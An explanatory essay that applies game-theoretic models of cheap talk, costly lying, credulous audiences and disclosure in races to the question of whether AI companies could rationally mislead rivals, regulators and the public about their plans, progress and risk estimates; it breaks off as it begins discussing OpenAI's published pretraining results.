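# Can it be rational for AI companies to mislead others about their intentions and their view of the risks?

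## What counts as deception about intentions, and who is being deceived?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of their leaders have said publicly that such systems could do great harm, and the companies keep competing to build them. Outsiders who want to judge the danger, or decide how to regulate it, depend a good deal on what the companies choose to tell them. Whether a company might benefit from hiding or misstating its plans and fears depends partly on facts about that company, but it is also a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

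Game theorists use the term *private information* for what one player knows and the others do not. AI companies have a lot of it. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders see such models only by invitation. Four developers gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), along with unpublished facts about their use of AI and their pace of progress. The companies decided which of those facts METR could publish, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

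### Lying, deception and damage

Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish lying from deceiving, and no definition of lying is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. The economist Joel Sobel has proposed definitions that suit strategic settings because they distinguish between what a speaker says, what the audience comes to believe, and what the audience then does.

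*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, regardless of the speaker's motive or the effect on the listener. Many dictionaries and philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel leaves out this requirement, so one can ask separately whether a lie misled anyone.

A message is *deceptive* if the speaker could have sent another one that would have left the audience's beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose a company knows that its new model is dangerous, while the public puts the chance of this at 10%. A vague warning would raise that figure to 20%, and a full account would raise it to 90%. A company that issues the vague warning has deceived the public on this definition, even though the public now knows more than it did before, because the full account would have brought the public closer to the truth. The same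 test applies to *concealment*, which means withholding something one knows or believes without stating a falsehood. Concealment is deceptive whenever the company chooses it to keep its audience further from the truth than another available choice would have.

That definition is broad enough to include a firm that guards an ordinary trade secret, and it doesn't imply that deception is wrong. Sobel's third term, *damage*, is narrower. A message is damaging if it leads the audience to a worse decision than another message would have. Deception can occur without damage, as when a doctor spares a dying patient the details. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, uses a standard closer to damage. Under its guidelines, as Sobel describes them, an omission can be deceptive, but there must be a material effect on a reasonable consumer.

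Suppose an AI company expects to finish its next model in six months but says it will take three. It has done this with every model, so every rival and investor has learned to double the announced figure. The announcement is a lie, but it deceives no one. Sobel calls inflated claims that the audience fully discounts "puffery".

Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 is an alleged example of deception without a lie. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, credited the model Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", a leaderboard that ranks chat models by people's votes between rival answers. The version Meta released for download was a different one. Willison (2025) also quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions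 and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes, despite its headline, that Meta had labelled the model correctly and that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid custom versions. The sentence in the announcement was therefore true, but Meta could plainly have written a clearer one, and what it expected readers to conclude remains in dispute.

### False intentions and abandoned plans

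Statements about the future need more care, because a company can sincerely plan to do something and later change its plans. If a company pledges to stop training when its tests show a certain danger, but then continues anyway, the broken pledge does not by itself prove that the company lied.

According to the philosopher Neri Marsili's *Lying by promising* (2016), a speaker who promises to do something lies if, at that moment, they intend not to do it, believe it will not happen, or both. Marsili illustrates the second condition with a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week and intends to try, but thinks the damage is so serious that the attempt will almost certainly fail. When Marsili gave native English speakers stories of insincere promises, they judged the promises to be lies both when the speaker didn't intend to keep them and when the speaker didn't believe they would be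 kept.

The leaders of an AI company can be in much the same position as the mechanic. They may sincerely want to pause at the first sign of danger but think it very likely that competition will prevent them. If they promise a pause without disclosing that doubt, they lie on Marsili's account, even if their intentions are good. Leaders who expected to keep the promise and changed their minds when a rival pulled ahead did not lie. But they may still deceive regulators later if the company drops the plan and lets them go on relying on the old announcement, because its silence leaves them further from the truth than a short correction would have. To judge such a case, we need to know when the leaders stopped meaning or believing the pledge and when they told anyone.

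### What a company can misstate, and to whom

Besides its plans, a company can misstate its progress and its estimate of the risk, and it can understate or overstate each. It may understate its progress so that a rival doesn't speed up in response (a reaction known as *pursuit*), or overstate it to attract investors. It may tell regulators that it will be more cautious than it intends to be, and tell shareholders that it will move faster than it intends to. It may understate the risk to reassure the public, or overstate it to encourage government action. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. A leading firm that agreed would have a motive to exaggerate the risk.

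Risk estimates are also the hardest of these to show to be deceptive. If a chief executive privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and says 2% in an interview, that looks like a lie. But nobody else can observe what the executive believes, and the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both numbers. Sobel discusses the same problem with a weather forecaster who announces a 5% chance of rain despite having information that points to 95%. He would like to call the forecast a lie, but recognizes that an observer may be unable to show that the forecaster knew better.

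The audiences differ in what they know and in what they can do. Employees may have used an unreleased model. Investors can sell, regulators can demand documents, rivals can change their research plans, and the public can mostly vote, buy or protest. A public statement reaches all of them at once, so a company cannot easily tell investors that it is far ahead and rivals that it is behind. They will not all interpret the statement the same way, and anyone who ignores it cannot be deceived by it. Sobel describes a "credulous" listener, who takes words at their accepted meaning, and a listener who allows for the speaker's motives. The same boast may mislead a newspaper reader but have no effect on an engineer at a competing laboratory.

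### A race between two companies

Rivals are the easiest audience to analyze with game theory, and a very small model is enough to introduce the ideas. Companies A and B each choose whether to develop AI carefully or to race, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, in units of whatever the companies care about.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
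| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from care and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* care, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. The outcome is an *equilibrium* because neither company would gain by changing its strategy if the other kept its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at the RAND Corporation first studied in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

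The numbers are illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, print almost the same table, with 2 where this one has 1, and warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. They also deny that the payoffs are ordered this way in the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. They think that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that victory may not bring the dominance racers hope for, so the winner's payoff of 4 is too high.

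With the payoffs in the table, A gains nothing by lying to B about its intentions, because B races whatever it believes about A. Beliefs begin to matter once the payoffs include the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that both bear a shared cost if either accelerates. When that cost exceeds the extra reward from racing alone, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which mutual care and mutual racing are both equilibria.

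The extra reward from racing alone in the table is 1, so a shared cost of 2 is enough to outweigh it. Suppose B is convinced of that cost. B then believes that mutual care is still worth 3 to it, but that racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing −1 and being careful alone −2. B therefore wants to do whatever A does. If *q* is the probability that A will be careful, B expects 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) from care and 2*q* − (1 − *q*) from racing, so care is better when *q* is above one half.

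What B does not know is how A sees the danger. A worried A would be careful if it expected care in return. An unworried A still sees the original table and will race. B starts out giving the worried A a 40% chance, which is too low, so B would race. Then A announces that it is worried and will be careful. Suppose B thinks that a worried A would always say this and an unworried A would say it half the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

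0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57,

and B switches to care. If A is in fact unworried, it has told a lie. It has also deceived B, since a frank answer would have taken B's belief to zero, and damaged B, which gets −2 instead of −1. A collects 4 instead of 1.

This arrangement, which favors A, is not an equilibrium. An unworried A gains 3 by making the announcement, so it will always make it. Once B allows for this, B learns nothing from the announcement, its belief stays at 40%, and it races. With private information, an equilibrium requires that no player gains by changing strategy and that beliefs fit the strategies the players actually follow. Under the second requirement, announcements tend to lose their influence when lying carries no penalty, and penalties can restore some of it. Deception is still possible in equilibrium. Sobel gives examples in which the audience reasons perfectly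 and is right on average, but is still misled about the particular speaker.

The size of the danger determines which kind of game the companies are playing, so they have a reason to care what others believe about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a richer model, where two firms continuously adjust their speed and disaster becomes more likely as capabilities outrun safety. It is an equilibrium for both firms to race when the risk is low, but not when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both possible.

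### Rational for whom?

"Rational" here means only that an action serves the actor's aims, given what the actor believes. Calling deception rational does not praise it, and whether it is rational can depend on who is deceiving.

A lie that helps a company win an AI race may be rational for the company but ruinous for everyone else. In the first table, racing is rational for company A, but the two companies' payoffs total 2 when 6 was possible. The table leaves out society at large. Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster as hurting firms only by ending their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

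Leaders' interests can differ from their company's. A chief executive who plans to sell shares this year may profit from a reassuring lie that leads to fines and lost trust for the company three years later. Conversely, an executive who faces personal legal liability may refuse to tell a lie that would have made the company a lot of money. Mills reports a different concern among some researchers and staff with direct knowledge of the matter, who fear executives will put profits before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", citing a delay to the training of a recent model. Neither the employees' fears nor these replies show what the executives would do if a frank statement served the public and hurt the firm.

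## When can a lie fool a rival who expects lies?

In the race between companies A and B, an unworried A would always claim to be worried, so B would ignore the claim. A's claim was *cheap talk*, the economists' term for a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds no one and can't be checked by the listener. But listeners can sometimes learn from cheap talk. How much they learn depends on how closely their interests match the speaker's and on whether everyone in the audience thinks as hard as B did.

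### How much information gets through

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the danger, so a danger of 60 calls for a strictness of 60. The company also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, but it always wants them 10 points looser than the regulator does.

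Because of this disagreement, the company cannot credibly report precise figures. If the regulator took them at face value, the company would understate them by 10 points. If the regulator added 10 points to every report to compensate, the company would understate them by 20, and so on.

A vaguer report can still be believed. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to "low" with a strictness of 35, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 85. A company whose model is exactly at 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from both responses. Any company below 70 prefers the response to "low" and any company above it prefers the response to "high", so none gains by lying. A company at 90 would like to lower the regulator's estimate by 10 points, but saying "low" would make the rules 50 points less strict. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell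 and Rabin, 1996) explains the general result in the same way, saying that a speaker may find every available exaggeration too large to be tempting.

The cutoff in this example is 50 plus twice the gap between what the two sides want. As the gap grows, "low" covers more of the scale, so the regulator learns less from hearing it. At a gap of 25 the cutoff reaches 100, every company says "low", and the regulator learns nothing.

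There is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when the two share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Promises to be careful

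Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.

In the original race table, "we will be careful" fails both. If B is careful, A gets 3 instead of 0 when A is careful too, and 4 instead of 1 when A races. A therefore wants B to be careful whatever A plans to do, and would make the promise in either case. Even if B trusted A and was careful, A would do better by racing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives the general rule that talk is uninformative in every equilibrium when the sender always wants the same response.

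It can be hard to tell whether an AI company's statements of care are sincere. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes several. Anthropic describes itself as "dedicated to building systems that people can rely on". Google DeepMind says it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". All three companies may mean what they say, but a company that intended to race could publish the same sentences, so a rival can't use them to work out who is sincere.

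Promises have a better chance when both companies fear a shared disaster. Suppose the payoffs are now these:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

As in the earlier game with a shared cost, there are two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both race, and both companies do best when both are careful. With these payoffs, B prefers to be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that A will be careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

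A's promise is now self-committing, because if B believes it and takes care, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The game theorist Robert Aumann nevertheless argued, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that such a promise is not credible. Suppose A distrusts B and has decided to race. A will still promise care, because it gets 3 if B is careful and 2 if B races. Since A would make the same promise whatever it planned, Aumann concluded that an agreement to be careful "conveys no information about what the players will do". His argument depends on the difference between 3 and 2. If a racing company got 2 whatever its rival did, it would have no reason to make a false promise.

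Farrell and Rabin accept that the promise is not self-signaling, but they suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the players coordinate. It might do so because, as Charness (2000) explains in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, a speaker who expects the listener to believe the promise does best by keeping it, so the listener's trust can be self-fulfilling. Charness also cites Farrell's earlier suggestion that Aumann's objection is compelling if A chooses its action before speaking, but less clearly so if A speaks first.

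Charness tested the dispute on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds for money with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent a written note stating an intended move. In stag hunts, 16% of pairs reached the best outcome without notes and 86% did with them. Senders who promised the cooperative move kept their promise 94% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about 10% of those did.

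When senders in a stag hunt had to fix their move before writing the note, 82% promised to cooperate, but only 57% of those who promised had chosen to. Results varied greatly between groups. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, let both players send messages and got results closer to Aumann's view. According to Charness, their players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time and made it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Promises helped in both experiments, but far less reliably in Clark and colleagues'.

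An AI company that has bought its chips and started training before it speaks resembles the senders who moved first, and its promises deserve similar caution. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Other heads of American AI firms, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Aumann's argument applies to all of them, since each would like the other companies to slow down whether or not their own did. A suspicious competitor therefore needs more than their statements to believe them, though this is not evidence that any of them was insincere.

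Fudenberg and Koh's model gives that competitor a further reason for doubt. If companies can hide new capabilities until release, a longer delay lets a company that breaks an understanding build a larger lead before its rivals respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A rival may also judge a company more by its past conduct than by its promises. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier actions, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

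### The feint at Calais

Unlike the two companies in the stag hunt, which both prefer the same outcome, military enemies want opposite things. They still sometimes deceive each other with messages that are easy to fake. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) asks why the Germans paid attention to a message that their enemy could so easily fake. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to attack Normandy and then land at Calais, which was the better place to land.

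Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, a paper published in 2003, answers both with a simple game. The Allies announce a target, and then both sides choose at the same time. An attack on an undefended Calais is worth *a* to the Allies, where *a* is greater than 1, and an attack on an undefended Normandy is worth 1. Whatever the Allies gain, the Germans lose. Crawford's numerical examples set *a* at 1.4:

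| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | 1.4, −1.4 | 0, 0 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

If everyone is fully rational, and knows that everyone else is, the Germans ignore the announcement, so it fools nobody. Any information in it would help them and so hurt the Allies, who would stop providing it. Both sides then choose at random. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), or about 42%, and the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability. The Allies gain 0.58 on average.

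Crawford then drops the assumption that everyone is fully rational. Some players are naive and think only a few steps ahead. Naive receivers are either *believers*, who prepare for the announced attack, or *inverters*, who assume the announcement is a lie and prepare for the opposite. Naive senders all attack Calais, but some say so truthfully and others announce Normandy. The remaining players are sophisticated. They can't tell which type they are facing, but they know how common each type is and choose the best response.

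Suppose that 45% of possible German commanders are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Of the possible Allied commanders, 20% are truthful, 60% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. If a sophisticated German expects sophisticated Allies to bluff and hears "Calais", the message is equally likely to come from a truthful commander who will attack Calais or a sophisticated one who will attack Normandy. Defending Calais has a 50% chance of losing 1, and defending Normandy has a 50% chance of losing 1.4, so defending Calais is better. If the German hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar who will attack Calais. Sophisticated Germans therefore defend Calais whatever they hear.

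Sophisticated Allies can work this out. If they announce Calais and attack Normandy, they win 1 against both the believers and the sophisticated Germans, for an average of 0.85. If they announce Normandy and attack Calais, they win 1.4 but only against the believers, for an average of 0.63. So they land in Normandy after pretending they will attack Calais, as the real Allies did.

Both sides play *pure strategies* here, meaning they don't randomize. Believers lose 1.04 on average, because the naive liars and the sophisticated Allies both fool them. Sophisticated Germans lose only 0.20. They sometimes defend the wrong place, but they know the announcement might be a bluff and accept the smaller of two possible losses. A liar can therefore beat a rival who expects lies without misleading that rival about the odds.

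How many believers this requires depends on how many sophisticated senders there are. A lie is the right message to send only if believers outnumber inverters. If there are fewer than *a* sophisticated senders for each truthful one, as in the example, believers can be quite rare. If sophisticated senders are more common than that, exploitation continues only if believers make up more than 1/(1 + *a*) of the receivers, or about 42%. A bigger prize would lower this threshold, to 25% at *a* = 3.

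Below that share, when sophisticated senders are common, both sophisticated sides randomize in equilibrium, because the sophisticated Germans meet too many bluffs to defend Calais every time. Their randomizing cancels any gain from fooling naive players, so everyone gets the same average payoff as in the fully rational game. The sophisticated players thus protect the believers without meaning to.

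An audience that expects lies also gives the sender a reason to tell the truth. In a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford retells, the defeated general Cao Cao must flee by one of two roads. His pursuer Kongming waits beside the worse one and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a decoy, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. In the model, sophisticated senders also tell the truth whenever inverters outnumber believers.

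The model fits AI companies best when one company's gain is another's loss, for example when a company hints that it will concentrate on one product so that competitors neglect another. But a rival laboratory's leaders can study such a hint at length, and probably few of them are pure believers. They also deal with the same competitors repeatedly, and Crawford suggests that sophisticated types would become more common over time until no one could exploit anyone. The model fits less well when the same disaster could destroy both companies, because their interests are then no longer opposed.

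### When lies have a price

Lying often has drawbacks for the liar. An auditor may catch the lie, staff have to spend time making the numbers look right, and some people simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these drawbacks as a penalty that rises faster and faster with the size of the lie. In the model's equilibrium, nearly everyone still exaggerates, and listeners discount what they hear.

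Suppose each company has a true safety score that only it knows, and wants a regulator to believe the score is 10 points higher. The company's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between what the regulator believes and what the company wants it to believe. The penalty for lying is *k* times the square of the exaggeration. If the regulator believes the true score, raising that belief by one point reduces the company's dissatisfaction by about 2 × 10. If the company already exaggerates by *e* points, adding one more raises the penalty by about 2*ke*. Ignoring the ends of the scale for now, these two amounts are equal when *e* is 10/*k*, so at *k* = 1 every company overstates its score by 10 points.

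The regulator knows this and subtracts 10. A company with a true score of 60 claims 70, and the regulator concludes that the score is 60, so the company incurs the penalty without misleading the regulator. If it admitted to 60, the regulator would still subtract 10 and conclude 50. The company's total loss would then be 400, all from dissatisfaction with the regulator's belief, compared with 200 when it lies. On the definition of deception used so far, the lie is not deceptive but the honest answer is, because it leaves the regulator further from the truth.

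Companies exaggerate less when the penalty is larger. At *k* = 2 they exaggerate by only 5 points, and their claims approach the truth as the penalty grows without limit. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, their claims become extremely inflated.

A different problem arises at the top of the scale, where a company with a true score of 98 can't claim 108. Kartik shows that companies with high enough scores all make the highest possible claim, so listeners can't tell exactly how good each one is. An outsider has the same difficulty if every leading laboratory describes its safety work as the best in the world.

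### Expert rivals and the lay public

In Kartik's main model, every listener knows how much to subtract from the speaker's claim. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider an audience in which some listeners believe every word. Suppose a company still wants the average listener to rate its safety 10 points too high, there is no penalty for lying, and a quarter of the audience is credulous. In equilibrium the company overstates its score by 40 points. The sophisticated listeners subtract 40 and reach the truth, but the credulous quarter rate the company 40 points too high, so the average rating is 10 points too high, as the company wanted. If half the audience were credulous, an overstatement of 20 would be enough. The company can therefore tell larger lies when fewer listeners are credulous, and those who still believe it end up further from the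 truth.

This exact result holds only if the scale has no upper limit. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, also find inflated language and biased actions when the listener may be naive, but the message carries more precise information than it would if the listener were certain to be strategic. A speaker who might be taken literally has to avoid claiming too much, which limits exaggeration much as a penalty for lying would.

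Stock analysts have faced this kind of audience. Crawford recounts that Henry Blodget of the investment bank Merrill Lynch gave no internet stock either of the two lowest ratings between 1999 and 2001. According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Blodget kept a favorable rating on one stock while its price fell from over $22 to around $4, and disparaged it in private emails. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that investors respond differently to the same recommendation, which suggests that some discount it and others don't.

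Experiments give some reason to think that people believe a sender too much even when they know the sender has a motive to lie. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported it to a receiver, who had to guess it. When both wanted an accurate guess, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When senders wanted the guess to be 2 too high, their reports should in theory have carried no information. Senders did exaggerate, but they still reported higher numbers when the true number was higher. Receivers trusted the reports more than they should have, although they knew what senders wanted.

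A rival laboratory can compare an AI company's public claim with its own AI systems, and it has a good idea of why the company is making the claim. Most laypeople lack both advantages. So if a chief executive misrepresents the company's plans or fears, the models predict that the lay public will bear most of the error, and that rivals will lose mainly when they have knowingly taken a risk. The size of the public's error depends on how many people believe what AI companies say, which the models treat as given.

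Even experts have trouble interpreting statements about danger, because they may not know which way the speaker wants to sway them. The listeners in Kartik's model know the direction and strength of the speaker's bias and correct for it. Suppose a chief executive honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. A listener who thinks the company wants regulation that would burden smaller competitors may revise this down to 10%. Another, who thinks the company is trying to keep investors calm, may revise it up to 30%. The executive cannot correct both listeners by changing the number.

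## Does it pay to hide or exaggerate progress in a race?

News that a competitor is ahead can make a company slow down or speed up. A company with little hope of catching up slows down because more spending looks like a waste, while one that is close behind speeds up because extra effort might still win the race. A leader would therefore like to look stronger than it is to a rival that would slow down, and weaker to one that would speed up.

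### A race with two breakthroughs

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, works out when a firm wants its rival to know about a success. In the model, two firms compete for a patent, and each needs two breakthroughs to win it. At every moment, each firm chooses how much effort to put in. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely, but doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

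Suppose first that each firm can see the other's progress. Let the patent be worth 100, and let an effort of *e* produce *e* breakthroughs a year on average and cost 50*e*² a year. If the firms hardly discount future payoffs, firm B's effort in equilibrium is as follows:

| | A has no breakthrough | A has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **B has no breakthrough** | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| **B has one breakthrough** | 0.38 | 0.67 |

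B's effort depends on how much it would gain from its next breakthrough. If neither firm has one yet, a breakthrough would raise the value of B's position from 26 to 62, a gain of 36. If A already has one, a breakthrough would draw B level and raise the value of its position from 8 to 33. That is a gain of only 25, so B makes less effort.

If B is one step from the patent, A's success has the opposite effect and makes B work much harder. While A is behind, B's position is worth 62, so winning would add 38. Once A draws level, B's position is worth only 33, so winning would add 67.

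A is always better off when B works less. So A wants B to believe that A has made a breakthrough if B hasn't made one, and that A hasn't if B has. This is true whatever A's own progress, so even a firm that is behind may want to look weak. But A usually can't see B's progress and has to guess which impression would help.

If A could only make claims that B couldn't check, B would learn to ignore them. Kocourek instead assumes *verifiable disclosure*, where a firm can reveal evidence that its rival can check. It can withhold the evidence but not fake it. One of Kocourek's examples is SpaceX, whose launches show what its rockets can do without revealing the technology behind them. A firm cannot prove that it hasn't made a breakthrough, so the only way to look weaker is to stay silent.

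As the race goes on without an announcement, each firm thinks it more likely that the other has secretly made its first breakthrough. This belief levels off short of certainty, because a rival that succeeded long ago would probably have won the patent by now. A firm with no breakthrough gradually becomes discouraged and reduces its effort, while a firm with one keeps increasing its effort.

Now suppose A makes its first breakthrough and can prove it. If B has none, the proof discourages B, which is what A wants. But if B has already made a breakthrough, or makes one later, knowing about A's success makes B work harder. Once A reveals its breakthrough, B will never reveal one of its own, so if B secretly draws level, only B knows the race is close. B then works harder than A, and A is worse off than B.

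A firm therefore never reveals a breakthrough if it knows that its rival already has one. If neither has revealed anything, a successful firm's choice in Kocourek's numerical results depends on how difficult the research is. When it is difficult, the firm reveals its success at once, because the rival will probably remain unsuccessful and discouraged for a long time. When it is easy, neither firm ever reveals, because each expects the other to catch up quickly. At intermediate difficulty, a successful firm wants the information to come out but prefers that its rival go first, so each randomizes over whether to reveal.

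The firms do better on average when they can choose whether to disclose their progress than when disclosure is impossible or compulsory. This result covers only the firms' payoffs, so it is not an argument against requiring disclosure to protect the public.

AI companies may not be racing toward a single finish line, as firms in a patent race are. Kocourek contrasts the patent race with a model by Hörner (2004), in which the race never ends, the current leader keeps earning money, and competition isn't necessarily fiercest when the firms are closest. Kocourek also assumes that a firm can prove its success without giving away any technology, but an AI company may give its rivals useful hints when it demonstrates an AI model or warns the public about what a new one can do. This makes silence more attractive than Kocourek's results suggest. On the other hand, the only audience in Kocourek's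 model is a rival, and an AI company may want to show its progress to investors and customers even if that spurs its competitors.

Companies can also benefit from hiding failures. In a model by Akcigit and Liu (2015) that Kocourek describes, a firm that has abandoned a dead end stays silent so that its rival will waste money on it. An AI company that gives up on a research method has the same reason to say nothing.

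### When the winner may cause a disaster

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model a race in which the winner's technology may cause a disaster for everyone, unlike a patent race, where the loser only misses a prize. They ask whether the disaster becomes more likely when companies know how capable their rivals are.

Each of two companies has a capability *x*, drawn at random from a range that both know, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, its technology works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A company gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely it gets 1 minus the *enmity*, a number that measures how much it minds losing. If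 A's chance of winning is *p*, its expected payoff is

*p* × *s*(A) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − enmity) × *s*(B).

How far a lead in performance improves the chance of winning depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*. The formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in performance)).

When *m* is 0, A wins half the time, whatever its lead. With a lead of 0.1, A wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 99% when *m* is 50. Emery and colleagues expect a more decisive race, meaning a higher *m*, if progress comes mostly from running known methods on more computing power, and a less decisive one if researchers don't know which algorithms will work.

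The analysis covers three cases. In the "unknown" case, neither company knows even its own capability. In the "private" case, each knows only its own. In the "public" case, each knows its own and its rival's. In the first two cases, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless there is no risk, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory. Risk generally rises in the public case too, though the result is weaker.

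The effect of openness is easiest to see when the company with the better performance always wins, as in an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the two companies know each other's capability. If the leader chose full safety, the other company would get only 0.1 from losing, so it would rather win with any safety level above 0.1. By cutting its safety from 1 to 0.1, it could make up a gap of 0.9. The leader can therefore keep full safety and still win only if it is at least 0.9 ahead. With a smaller lead, the highest safety level that still lets it win is the lead divided by 0.9.

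Consider a company with a capability of 1.5, when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, the model's formula gives it a safety level of 0.79, and so a 21% chance of disaster if it wins. If both companies learn that the rival is at 0.3, the leader chooses full safety and there is no risk of disaster. If they learn that the rival is at 1.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.22, and the chance of disaster rises to 78%. The leader wins either way, and its payoff equals its safety level, so in this example its interest coincides with the public's, and it benefits from openness only when the rival is far behind.

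The same formulas, averaged over all possible capabilities, give a 38% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 30% when they are private. If companies don't even know their own capability, cutting corners isn't worth the risk, so the chance of disaster is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that openness could be dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that this depends on the race being highly decisive. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when the decisiveness parameter, *m*, is above 6. At that level, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

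In less decisive races, a company that is behind wins more often, which adds to the danger because such companies take more risks. But cutting corners also brings less benefit, which encourages safety. Companies become much safer when they know they are far apart in capability. If they can't see each other's capability, they never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so they remain willing to take risks. Openness therefore lowers the average chance of disaster in these races.

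These results describe the effects of information, but the companies in the model don't decide what to reveal. The model also treats the race as a single choice, so a company can't react as the race unfolds. When Emery and colleagues allowed the loser's technology to cause harm too, the danger increased for plausible parameter values, partly because each company relied on the other's safety efforts.

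Based on the model, companies could argue that secrecy serves the public interest. If the race is close and decisive, hiding one's progress may keep a rival from cutting corners. But outsiders could check that argument only if they knew how close the race was, and the company would be withholding that information.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predict a sample of its own code. Competitors normally have to guess this information. An AI model first learns to predict text in *pretraining*, using a very large body of text. Its progress is measured by its *loss* on text it has not seen, or by the equivalent measure *perplexity*, and lower is better.

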